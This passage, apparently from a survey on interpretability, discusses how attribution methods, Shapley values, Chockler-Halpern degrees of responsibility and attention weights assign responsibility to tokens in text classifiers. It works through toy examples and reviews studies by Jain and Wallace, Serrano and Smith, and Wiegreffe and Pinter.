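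Scores can also change when the method stays the same but the model changes slightly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes ten copies of a language model with small random changes to their weights, and ranks tokens by attention in each. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88 percent swapped order more than a tenth of the time, and "extremely" and "poor" did so half the time. The average rank correlation between copies was 0.64. The suggested reason is that neighbouring words often carry overlapping information, so a slightly different model can rely on either. Each ranking may be correct for its own model, but a heatmap may no longer apply after retraining.

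### What an author has to report

Sarpong and Commey trace most of these conflicts to five choices: how a method represents a missing feature, what it compares the input with, which path it follows between the two, how it samples altered inputs, and what quantity it passes back through the network. They conclude that a disagreement is evidence about the model only if the methods share these choices. By this standard, the 0 from occlusion and the 1/2 from integrated gradients don't conflict.

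One proposed checklist for studies that report attribution scores has ten items. Six of them determine what a score means or how exactly it was computed, and the toy review shows how much each can matter.

| What the author states | One choice | Score of "superb" | Another choice | Score of "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and output | Capped output (integrated gradients) | 1/2 | Sum before the cap | 1 |
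| Unit | Single words (occlusion) | 0 | The phrase "superb and moving" | 1 for the phrase |
| Baseline | 0 for both words (integrated gradients) | 1/2 | 1/4 for both words | 1/4 |
| Missing words and altered texts | All versions count equally (LIME) | 1/2 | Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Path or sampling | Raise both words together (integrated gradients) | 1/2 | Raise "superb" first, then "moving" | 1 |
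| Approximation | Exact integral (integrated gradients) | 1/2 | Five points | 0.4 |

The other four items concern the evidence for the scores. Authors should state which formal properties the method has, such as completeness, and whether randomizing the model's weights changes the scores. They should also give at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and name the known failures that could apply. Authors can't simply copy the formal properties from a survey. One of Sarpong and Commey's tables lists LRP as implementation-invariant under its standard rules, but the proof by You and colleagues shows that AttnLRP's rule for products is not.

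Sarpong and Commey also suggest checks to make before reporting that two methods disagree. The methods should explain the same output in the same units, with the same baseline and the same treatment of missing features, and neither should have a large approximation error. Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods would fail these checks, since the methods computed different quantities. But its practical finding still holds, because the data scientists who met these conflicts were treating the scores as answers to the same question of which features mattered.

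The checklist doesn't determine which question that should be. An author could fill in all ten items for occlusion and truthfully report that neither "superb" nor "moving" had any effect on the toy review's verdict. Another could fill them in for integrated gradients and report 1/2 for each word, or use the other path and assign all the credit to "superb". To choose between these reports, we need a view on how to divide responsibility between two words when either would have been enough for the verdict.

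## How responsibility is divided among tokens that act together

The toy classifier calls "a superb and moving film" positive because of two words, either of which would have been enough. To divide responsibility between them, a researcher has to ask what the classifier would have done with one or both words missing. That is a causal question, and Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argued in *Why Attention is Not Explanation* that some popular experiments on neural networks cannot answer causal questions.

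### Changing one thing at a time

Grimsley and colleagues relied on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which an explanation should show what would have happened if things had been different. The evidence comes from what they call surgical interventions, which change one variable while other relevant variables stay constant. Attention weights depend on the hidden states, which depend on the whole text, so they concluded that nobody can change the weights while holding the rest of the system constant. They wrote that "by definition, attention is not explanation", at least not of the causal kind, and advised NLP researchers to look for non-causal explanations instead. For example, a graph of Königsberg's bridges explains why nobody could cross each of them exactly once, without mentioning any causes.

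This seems too strong even for attention. Jain and Wallace computed the hidden states once, then changed the attention weights without changing those states, which is about as precise as an intervention gets. They could not show that the model would ever produce those weights for that text, but that is a separate objection. In a more recent experiment on models that answer questions about images, *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) describes holding the total attention on the image fixed and changing only how it was distributed. The answers changed, though even "oracle" attention recovered only 49 to 60 percent of the cases under study.

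Grimsley and colleagues also thought that surgery fails when one variable affects another only through intermediate steps, because holding those steps constant blocks the effect. By that standard, a light switch could not cause a lamp to light, because it acts through the current. The causal models in *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) allow indirect effects, because an intervention sets one variable to a new value and everything downstream responds.

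Input tokens avoid most of this dispute because nothing inside the model produces them. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) treats the prompt as the only root variable, the only one that no other variable in the model affects. A researcher can swap one token for a placeholder, leave the others unchanged, and attribute any change in the output to the swap, even if the model reacts strangely to a text with a gap in it.

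Occlusion gave both words of praise a score of 0 because it changes only one token at a time, which doesn't divide the credit between them. A rule for dividing responsibility also has to account for what happens when several tokens change together.

### Two rules

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Imagine starting from an empty text and adding the tokens one by one. Each token changes the output by some amount when it arrives, and that amount may depend on which tokens are already there. A token's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

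$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[ f(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - f(P_i^\pi) \big]$$

Here $\pi$ runs through the $n!$ orders of the $n$ tokens, and $P_i^\pi$ is the set of tokens that come before token $i$ in order $\pi$. In the toy review, "superb" adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/2, as is the value of "moving". In every order, the tokens' contributions add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for the empty text, so the Shapley values do too.

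SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee, is a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values for a model's inputs. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* explains that, for text, a program turns a token "off" by deleting it or replacing it with a sampled token, and that a positive value means the token's presence raised the log probability of the output.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* starts with a problem in a test that lawyers often use for causes, which asks whether an outcome would have happened without a given event. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote passes this test, because the candidate would have won without it. Yet the votes plainly caused the victory. Halpern and Judea Pearl had already developed a solution, which is to let other things change before applying the test. If five of the voters had switched sides, the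 result would have been 6–5, and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive.

Chockler and Halpern turned the number of changes into a score. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome depends on this event. The other changes must not alter the outcome by themselves. The degree of responsibility is then

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and it is 0 for anything that is not a cause. Each voter has a degree of 1/6 in the 11–0 election, whereas each supporter of the winner has a degree of 1 in a 6–5 election. The definition deliberately ignores intentions, so it doesn't measure moral responsibility. Chockler and Halpern use "blame" for a separate quantity that depends on what an agent believed beforehand, which has no obvious counterpart for tokens.

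### When two out of three words are enough

Suppose a classifier looks for the words "superb", "moving" and "funny", and outputs 1 (positive) if at least two of them are present and 0 otherwise. In the review "a superb, moving and funny film", removing any one of the three words leaves the output at 1, so each word's removal score, the fall in output when only that word is removed, is 0.

A word changes the verdict only when it is the second word of praise added. Each of the three words comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the three values add up to 1.

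A word's degree of responsibility is based on $k$, the number of other words that must be removed before the verdict depends on it. If "funny" is removed, the verdict is still positive but now depends on "superb", so $k$ is 1. Each of the three words has a degree of 1/2. These degrees add up to 3/2, although the output rose by only 1, so they cannot be shares of a total.

The difference between the rules is clearer if we vary how many of the three words the classifier needs.

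| Words of praise needed | Removal score of each | Shapley value of each | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The Shapley value is 1/3 in every row because three equally important words account for the whole verdict. It is the same whether the verdict would survive the loss of two words or would change if any one were removed. The degree of responsibility differs between these cases, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure how well a system tolerates faults. But it doesn't show how many other words contributed. They noticed that a voter likewise has a degree of 1 both in a 1–0 election and as one of the hundred supporters in a 100–99 election. They thought "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and mentioned that Halpern was working on a version based on the Shapley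 value. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also warns that the degree does not behave like a probability, although it lies between 0 and 1.

Neither rule reflects much of a word's strength when the output is a yes-or-no verdict. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch with a limit of 999 pounds that collapses under 1,000 pounds of garbage, 900 left by one person and 100 by another. Intuitively, the first person is more responsible. But the porch would have held without either load, so the formula gives both people a degree of 1. (Chockler and Halpern put it at 1/2, which seems to be a slip, and the weights they propose adding wouldn't separate the two people either.) The Shapley values for the collapse are also equal, at 1/2 each. They are 900 and 100 only if we explain the total load instead of the collapse. Similarly, explaining a classifier's logit instead of its final decision can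 show that "superb" counted for more than "nice", even when the decision needed both.

Another option is to hold each token fully responsible instead of dividing responsibility among them. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock, and both rocks hit a bottle at the same time, when either one alone would have broken it. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But under a standard principle of American tort law that Chockler and Halpern cite, the owner can recover the bottle's full price from Suzy if Billy can't pay. The same principle would make "superb" and "moving" each fully responsible for the toy verdict.

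People's judgements seem to follow Chockler and Halpern's rule fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. The rule predicted participants' judgements of each player's responsibility better than a simple but-for test did. This suggests how readers might understand a heatmap that is presented as showing responsibility, but it isn't evidence about what any classifier did.

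### "Not bad"

In the examples so far, all the words push the same way. In "not bad", one word reverses the other. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these outputs, with positive numbers for a positive verdict:

- an empty text: 0
- "not": 0
- "bad": −1
- "not bad": +1

Removing "not" from "not bad" leaves "bad" and lowers the output from 1 to −1, so the removal score of "not" is 2. Removing "bad" leaves "not" and lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the removal score of "bad" is 1. The scores add up to 3, which is three times the output they are supposed to explain.

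The Shapley values average over only two orders here. If "not" comes first, it adds 0 and then "bad" adds 1. If "bad" comes first, it adds −1 and then "not" adds 2. So "not" gets (0 + 2)/2 = 1 and "bad" gets (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The values add up to the right total, but a heatmap of them would leave "bad" blank, as if it made no more difference than a word like "the", even though the verdict would not have been positive without it.

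The SHAP score of 0 for "bad" is an average of two effects that cancel out. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) shows that a SHAP score is a sum over levels, one for each number of other features already in place. Only the top level, where all the others are present, corresponds to the counterfactual test of changing one feature. For "bad", the top level is the text "not bad", where the word adds 1. The other level is the text "bad", where it subtracts 1. The input was "not bad", so it is debatable whether the classifier's reaction to "bad" alone should count towards explaining its output.

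Both words have a degree of responsibility of 1, because removing either one ends the positive verdict. The equal scores reflect that the verdict needs both words, but they don't show that "bad" on its own pushes the classifier towards a negative verdict. The Shapley value, by contrast, is larger for "not", the word that turned a negative text into a positive one.

The four outputs also show that the two words together do more than the sum of what each does alone (1 − 0 − (−1) = 2), which a pair of numbers can't convey. Researchers call this an interaction. The modified definition of causation that Halpern and Pass use lets other variables be held fixed only at their actual values, and it allows a group to be a cause. By this definition, no single word in the review with three words of praise is a cause of the positive verdict, but each pair of those words is.

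### What complete and linear scores cannot show

A score of 0 for "bad" is harmless as a term in a sum, but it can mislead readers who use it to predict what the model would do. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a real example. Liu and colleagues studied which eligibility criteria for cancer trials could be dropped, and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the outcome.

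Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such inferences can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. One is completeness, the adding-up property of integrated gradients. Here the baseline $\mu$ may contain many inputs, so the scores add up to the rise from its average output:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

The other property is linearity. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

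The theorem also assumes that features vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It further requires the class of possible models to contain functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere, a requirement that neural networks of moderate size meet.

A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 1. Completeness requires the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$, regardless of the values $f$ takes in between. One model's output might rise steadily from 0 to 1. Another's might rise from 0 to 1.5 and then fall, passing through 1 at the actual value. The feature gets a score of 1 in both models, but a slight increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Linearity extends this argument to models with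 many features. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both.

So if a user sees only the scores and wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, every decision rule satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is how often the rule is right when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is how often it is right when the second is true. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, and no rule based on these scores can exceed 0.5 on one without falling below 0.5 on the other.

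This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but they didn't use any text data. They tested whether the scores showed which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images.

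The theorem does not apply to linear models, where the scores determine the model's behaviour. Nor does it apply to plain gradients, which are not complete but reliably show whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. A user can also skip the scores and run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time without false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than the input.

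Whether the theorem applies to a token depends on the question. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proofs extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but a token that is either present or absent has only two. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover removing a token, although "not bad" shows that a needed word can still score 0. It is relevant to questions about small changes to an embedding, which is continuous. The theorem doesn't make the scores false. Integrated gradients correctly assigns "superb" half of the rise from an empty review, but we can't infer from this how the classifier would react to a slightly weaker word.

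*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each feature fail even for very simple functions if the input contains one group of correlated features. It also proves that scores for groups of features can succeed where separate scores fail. For "not bad", a single score of +1 for the phrase would be accurate, and a reader would not have to interpret a 0 for "bad". But somebody has to choose the groups, and a long text has far more possible groups than tokens.

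*The Attribution Impossibility* gives computer-checked proofs about feature rankings that are supposed to hold across retrained models. If equally good models rank two overlapping features in opposite orders, no single ranking can order the pair and be faithful to every model. This result doesn't rule out a claim about one fixed classifier and one text, which is all that token responsibility requires.

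### SHAP scores and interventions inside a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP scores predict the effects of real interventions. They scored internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small instead of its input tokens. They extracted 32,768 features from one layer with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, most of which are zero.

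The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained small classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews using these features, and computed SHAP scores for the classifiers' outputs.
2. They raised one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted its preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.
3. They compared the scores with the measured effects for 116 features that were active reasonably often.

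The size of a feature's score weakly predicted the size of its effect. The rank correlation was 0.256 for a linear classifier and 0.279 for a small neural network, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The sign of the score did not predict the direction of the effect, with correlations of −0.054 and −0.157 that Xie and Al-Moubayed could not distinguish from zero. The linear classifier's own weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.410. For the neural network, SHAP agreed with integrated gradients and gradient times input much more than any of them agreed with the interventions, so agreement between methods was poor evidence of their accuracy.

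In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, and checked whether the scores picked out the internal features that had changed. Given one changed and one unchanged feature, SHAP ranked the changed one higher 79 percent of the time after an insertion but only 52 percent of the time after a deletion, barely better than chance. The deletions did affect GPT-2's preference, which moved in the expected direction in 77 percent of cases. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

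These results are limited evidence against SHAP. The scores explained the added classifiers, but the interventions acted on GPT-2, so SHAP could have explained the classifiers correctly and still failed the test. GPT-2 Small is also a very small model from 2019, and in repeated samples of 20 features no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The study does show that a score's size and sign need separate checks, which matters for any heatmap that uses colour to show which tokens count for or against a verdict.

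### Computing what actually caused a prediction

Both rules can fail when the order of events inside a system matters. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, a woman with bad credit, is rejected. Approval would have required her to be a man with good credit, so gender and credit play identical roles in the relation between inputs and output. Any rule based only on this relation must treat them alike, and SHAP tends to split the responsibility about evenly between them, even though the bank never checked her credit.

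To identify the cause correctly, an analyst has to include an intermediate variable, whether the applicant failed a credit check, and hold it at its actual value. Alice did not fail one. If she had been a man and still had not failed one, the bank would have approved the loan, so her gender, not her credit, caused the rejection. A text classifier could work similarly, with one word stopping another from having any effect. If "actually led to the prediction" means the route the computation took, the inputs and outputs alone can't always show which token was responsible. A program can hold any number inside a network fixed, but someone has to work out which numbers correspond to a step like the credit check.

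Searching for actual causes is also slow. Chockler and Halpern proved that computing the degree of responsibility is very hard in general, even when every variable has only two values. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) shows that deciding what counts as a cause is still hard when the inputs affect the output directly and don't affect each other, so it approximates responsibility for regions of an image. Urbaniak and colleagues replace the exhaustive search with random sampling. Under the conditions they state, their score is positive exactly when something is an actual cause. However, a limited sample may miss a rare dependence, and the method needs a causal model of the system to sample from.

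Exact methods exist for restricted cases. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) presents an algorithm that returns every actual cause of a network's prediction, with degrees of responsibility as a by-product. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, used actual causality to define the exact importance of each variable in a logical formula, then scored explanation tools against it. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) points out that responsibility can be computed without access to a classifier's internals if the candidate causes are the feature values.

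These applications involve tables, images and logical formulas. Causal work on text has mostly addressed other questions. For example, *CausaLM* (2020) estimates how much a concept, such as the use of adjectives, affects a model's predictions. Nobody seems to have published Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility for the tokens of a text classifier, although the definition would apply directly.

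The size of the vocabulary is one obstacle. *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (2020) notes that a feature value gets a responsibility of 1 if any replacement flips the label, however many others do not. A token has tens of thousands of possible replacements. Deleting "superb" from a review with three words of praise may not change the label, but replacing it with "unwatchable" might make a real classifier label the review negative, which would raise the word's responsibility from 1/2 to 1. The proposed fix is to average over replacements, weighted by their probability. The score then depends on those probabilities, so an author would have to report them along with the baseline.

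## Whether attention weights show which tokens are responsible

Attention weights seem a convenient way to divide responsibility among tokens because they add up to 1 and take no extra work to read. In 2019, three studies tested whether the weights show what led to a prediction. The studies mostly used recurrent classifiers that few people would build now, so their numbers are only of historical interest, but researchers later made the same arguments about transformers.

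### Agreement with gradients and deletion

Jain and Wallace trained LSTM models to classify reviews, tweets, news articles and hospital records, and to answer questions and compare sentences. For each test text, they ranked the tokens by attention weight, by the size of the gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the token out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

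| Dataset | Attention and gradients (LSTM) | Attention and leave-one-out (LSTM) | Attention and gradients (averaging encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Each figure is an average for one of the dataset's two classes, and the figures for the other class are all within 0.1 of these. On IMDB, a tau of 0.37 means that attention and gradients ordered a little over two thirds of the token pairs the same way, compared with the half expected by chance.

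The last column comes from a simpler model, whose encoder processes each token separately before attention averages the results. In this model, attention agreed with gradients much better than it did with the LSTM encoder. Jain and Wallace therefore suspected that the LSTM lowers agreement by mixing information between tokens before attention weights them.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that unimportant tokens may add noise. Most tokens in an average film review matter very little, so their ranking is close to arbitrary, which lowers Kendall's tau. But the same noise affects gradients and leave-one-out scores, and these still agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention on nearly every dataset. The average difference in tau was more than 0.2.

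*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that Neely and colleagues later rejected this kind of comparison. They argued that agreement between methods is a proper test only if one of them is nearly ideal, and they found little correlation among a range of attribution methods. In the toy review "a superb and moving film", for example, gradients and occlusion both gave 0 to "superb" and "moving". Attention weights that picked out those two words would have disagreed with both measures but been a better guide to the verdict.

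### Moving the weights

Jain and Wallace's second experiment doesn't need another measure of importance. They kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the attention weights among them 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. For the review containing "what a waste of time", the median change was only 0.006. Many other texts also had small median changes, even when the original weights were concentrated on one token.

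They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. For a model with two classes, the search amounts to

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

Here $\alpha$ is the original set of weights, $\tilde{\alpha}$ is the new set, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted probability. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put their weight on entirely different tokens. The search often came close to this maximum, and it produced the weights that fell on "was" instead of "waste".

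Some simple algebra shows how this can happen. If the final layer is linear, with weights $\theta$, the model's logit is

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t, \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

The number $s_t$ is how strongly the hidden state at position $t$ pushes towards the class. Moving attention between two positions changes nothing if their pushes are equal. Take the made-up weights from the start (0.08, 0.08, 0.56, 0.08 and 0.21) and two imaginary classifiers, one that mixes information between positions and one that doesn't:

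| Classifier | Push of "what", "a", "waste", "of", "time" | Probability of negative, original weights | Probability of negative, all weight on "of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without mixing | 0, 0, 4, 0, 2 | 0.935 | 0.500 |
| With mixing | 2.6, 2.6, 2.8, 2.6, 2.6 | 0.938 | 0.931 |

In the second classifier, the encoder has copied the negative information from "waste" into every position, so all of the attention can go to "of" and the prediction still stays within the 0.01 limit.

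This also weakens Jain and Wallace's claim that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible. Their experiment showed that the hidden state at "was" could support the verdict, but not that the word "was" could, because that hidden state may carry information from "waste". To test the words themselves, they would have had to change the input. The experiment still shows a problem with heatmaps, since a reader who sees "was" shaded will think of the word and not of a vector that also encodes the surrounding words.

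### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith avoided this confusion by asking only about the hidden states. They trained classifiers with five or ten classes on questions from Yahoo Answers and on reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. After training, they set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed.

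Serrano and Smith first removed single attention weights. Removing the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, as it should if attention reflects importance. But for their main recurrent model, neither removal changed the decision for between 84 and 90 percent of the texts in each dataset. They thought this was partly because the evidence was spread across the text. For example, a question about sport may have several sentences that each reveal its topic.

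They therefore removed attention weights one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared four ways of ranking the weights: by size, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, by the product of the two, and at random.

Attention usually did better than the random order but often much worse than the gradients. In every model with an encoder, the texts where gradients needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1. The product of the two often did slightly better still. This makes sense given the algebra above, where a position's contribution is its weight times how strongly it pushes towards the chosen class. The gradient reflects the second factor, which a heatmap of attention weights leaves out.

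The encoder also affected how many attention weights had to be removed before a model's decision changed. In recurrent models, the decision often didn't change until most were gone, even in texts of several hundred tokens. It changed sooner in models whose encoder combined only a few neighbouring words, and much sooner in models without an encoder. Without an encoder, ranking by attention generally worked as well as ranking by gradients, or better.

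This is stronger evidence than the correlations because it doesn't depend on gradients being a correct measure of responsibility. If removing three hidden states changes the decision, but removing states in order of attention weight takes forty to change it, then the attention ranking did not identify the smaller set, however the researchers found it.

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) partly defended attention, also at the level of hidden states. They grouped the hidden states of all the test texts by attention rank, so that the first group contained the most attended state from each text, and estimated how much information each group carried about the model's output. With an LSTM encoder and the kind of attention that Jain and Wallace used, groups with higher attention tended to carry more information,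 except when the weights were nearly equal. This gives some support to the weights of a heatmap's one or two darkest tokens, but little to the weights of the lighter ones. The result is also an average over many texts, so it doesn't show that any single heatmap is correct.

### Four tests by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of its parameters. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters and chosen new ones separately for each text, so they had not shown that any model would produce such weights. They had also conceded that their attention layer might be unlikely to produce the new weights.

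Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first checks whether a task needs attention. They trained the same LSTM classifier with all attention weights fixed at the same value and compared its F1 score for the positive class with that of the version that learned its attention weights. On SST, the score fell only from 0.831 to 0.822. On the two news datasets, it fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets, reasoning that attention can't be an explanation if the task doesn't need it.

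For the second test, they trained eight more copies of the model from different random starting points to see how much attention varies from that change alone. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied a lot for records without diabetes, which makes it less impressive that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights for those records.

In the third test, they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't help. The fourth test supplied a rival set of weights, from a new LSTM model trained to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different positions. For each text, it minimized

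$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original. The first term is the difference between their predictions. The second rewards the new model for attention weights that diverge from the original's, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this produces one set of parameters that has to work for every text.

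| Model and weights (F1) | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, weights from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
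| Simple model, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the original LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. It usually did much worse with the adversary's weights, scoring 0.700 on IMDB, compared with 0.905 with the original LSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that ordinary attention captures something real about the words that an adversary can't easily imitate.

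They described this as "some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent", but responsibility does depend on the model. The simple model's good score suggests that the weights point to words that are informative about the right answer, but an LSTM could assign weights to such words without basing its own decision on them. The weights might also help the simple model by passing on context it can't see, because the LSTM reads the whole review before assigning them. For example, it can give "good" a low weight after "not". The test is good evidence that attention weights aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence about what the LSTM used.

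The adversary's own accuracy suggests the opposite. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, its attention on IMDB diverged from the original's by 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, yet its F1 score was 0.905, as good as the original's. Weights from the same setting reduced the simple model's F1 to 0.700. An LSTM can evidently classify reviews well while attending to positions whose words are poor evidence, presumably because its encoder has moved the useful information there. On the diabetes records, however, similar divergence reduced the adversary's F1 to 0.690.

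Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that adversaries exist for some tasks and that researchers should therefore be cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation. They also found that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easy it is to change the weights. For one IMDB review, Jain and Wallace's method put all of the attention on a single arbitrary word, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary spread it over several.

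Neither kind of adversary quite tests the responsibility definition, which concerns a fixed model and a fixed text. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights that the model had computed, leaving its other parameters unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter used weights that a model did compute, but they had to train a second model to get them. That model may rely on different words, so its heatmap and the original's could both be correct. Pruthi and colleagues provide stronger evidence against attention weights. They trained models to give gender words low weights while still using them, and removing those words lowered accuracy, which showed that the low weights were misleading.

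### Whether exclusivity is a fair demand

Both adversaries test exclusivity, a requirement that is hard to defend when several words in a text would each be enough for the prediction. Suppose a classifier without mixing is given "a superb and moving film", where "superb" and "moving" each have a push of 3 and the other words have none. The logit is 3 whether all of the attention is on "superb" or all of it is on "moving". These two sets of weights are as different as possible but give the same logit, so attention fails the exclusivity test completely.

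The heatmap still correctly shows what the model computed. If the model put all its attention on "superb", "superb" supplied the whole logit and "moving" supplied nothing. The alternative weights describe a computation that the model could have performed but didn't. Putting all the attention on "film" would have reduced the logit to 0, so the model does distinguish words of praise from other words.

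In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, the text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The model attended to the second "garden", and the search for adversarial attention weights moved its attention to the first without changing the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed that in question answering the adversarial weights tended to fall on another word of the right type, and didn't find this surprising.

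The test therefore partly measures how repetitive the text is. This fits the main exception in Jain and Wallace's results. When their model predicted that a patient had diabetes, very different attention weights usually changed the output, and they attributed this to a few tokens that strongly indicate the disease. The other tokens held too little evidence to produce the same output.

Exclusivity is a fairer demand on a heatmap meant to show every word that would have been enough. A heatmap that shades only "superb" fails that standard, which Jain and Wallace preferred. Alternative weights that fall on a word like "was" are also a reasonable concern, since the word is no evidence for the verdict. But the fault there lies in the encoder, which has mixed the words together. Researchers can detect this more directly by deleting "waste" and checking whether the encoder's output at "was" still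 pushes the model toward the same verdict.

### From one layer of attention to many

Attention is harder to interpret in a transformer because there are many more weights. Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, has 1,024 attention heads, each of which computes its own weights at every position. For a review of 179 tokens, the last position alone has more than 180,000 weights. To draw a heatmap, a researcher has to pick a head or a layer, or average the weights.

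Each layer also mixes more information from other words into each word's vector. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular to agree with "key". Above the third layer, the attention weights were nearly uniform. They explained that by then the vectors at different positions may all carry similar information, so it hardly matters which ones the model attends to.

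Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. It first averages the heads in each layer. It then allows for the residual connection, through which each position also passes its own vector directly to the next layer, by mixing the weights equally with the identity matrix $I$. Finally, it multiplies the layers together:

$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\, W^{(l)} + 0.5\, I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

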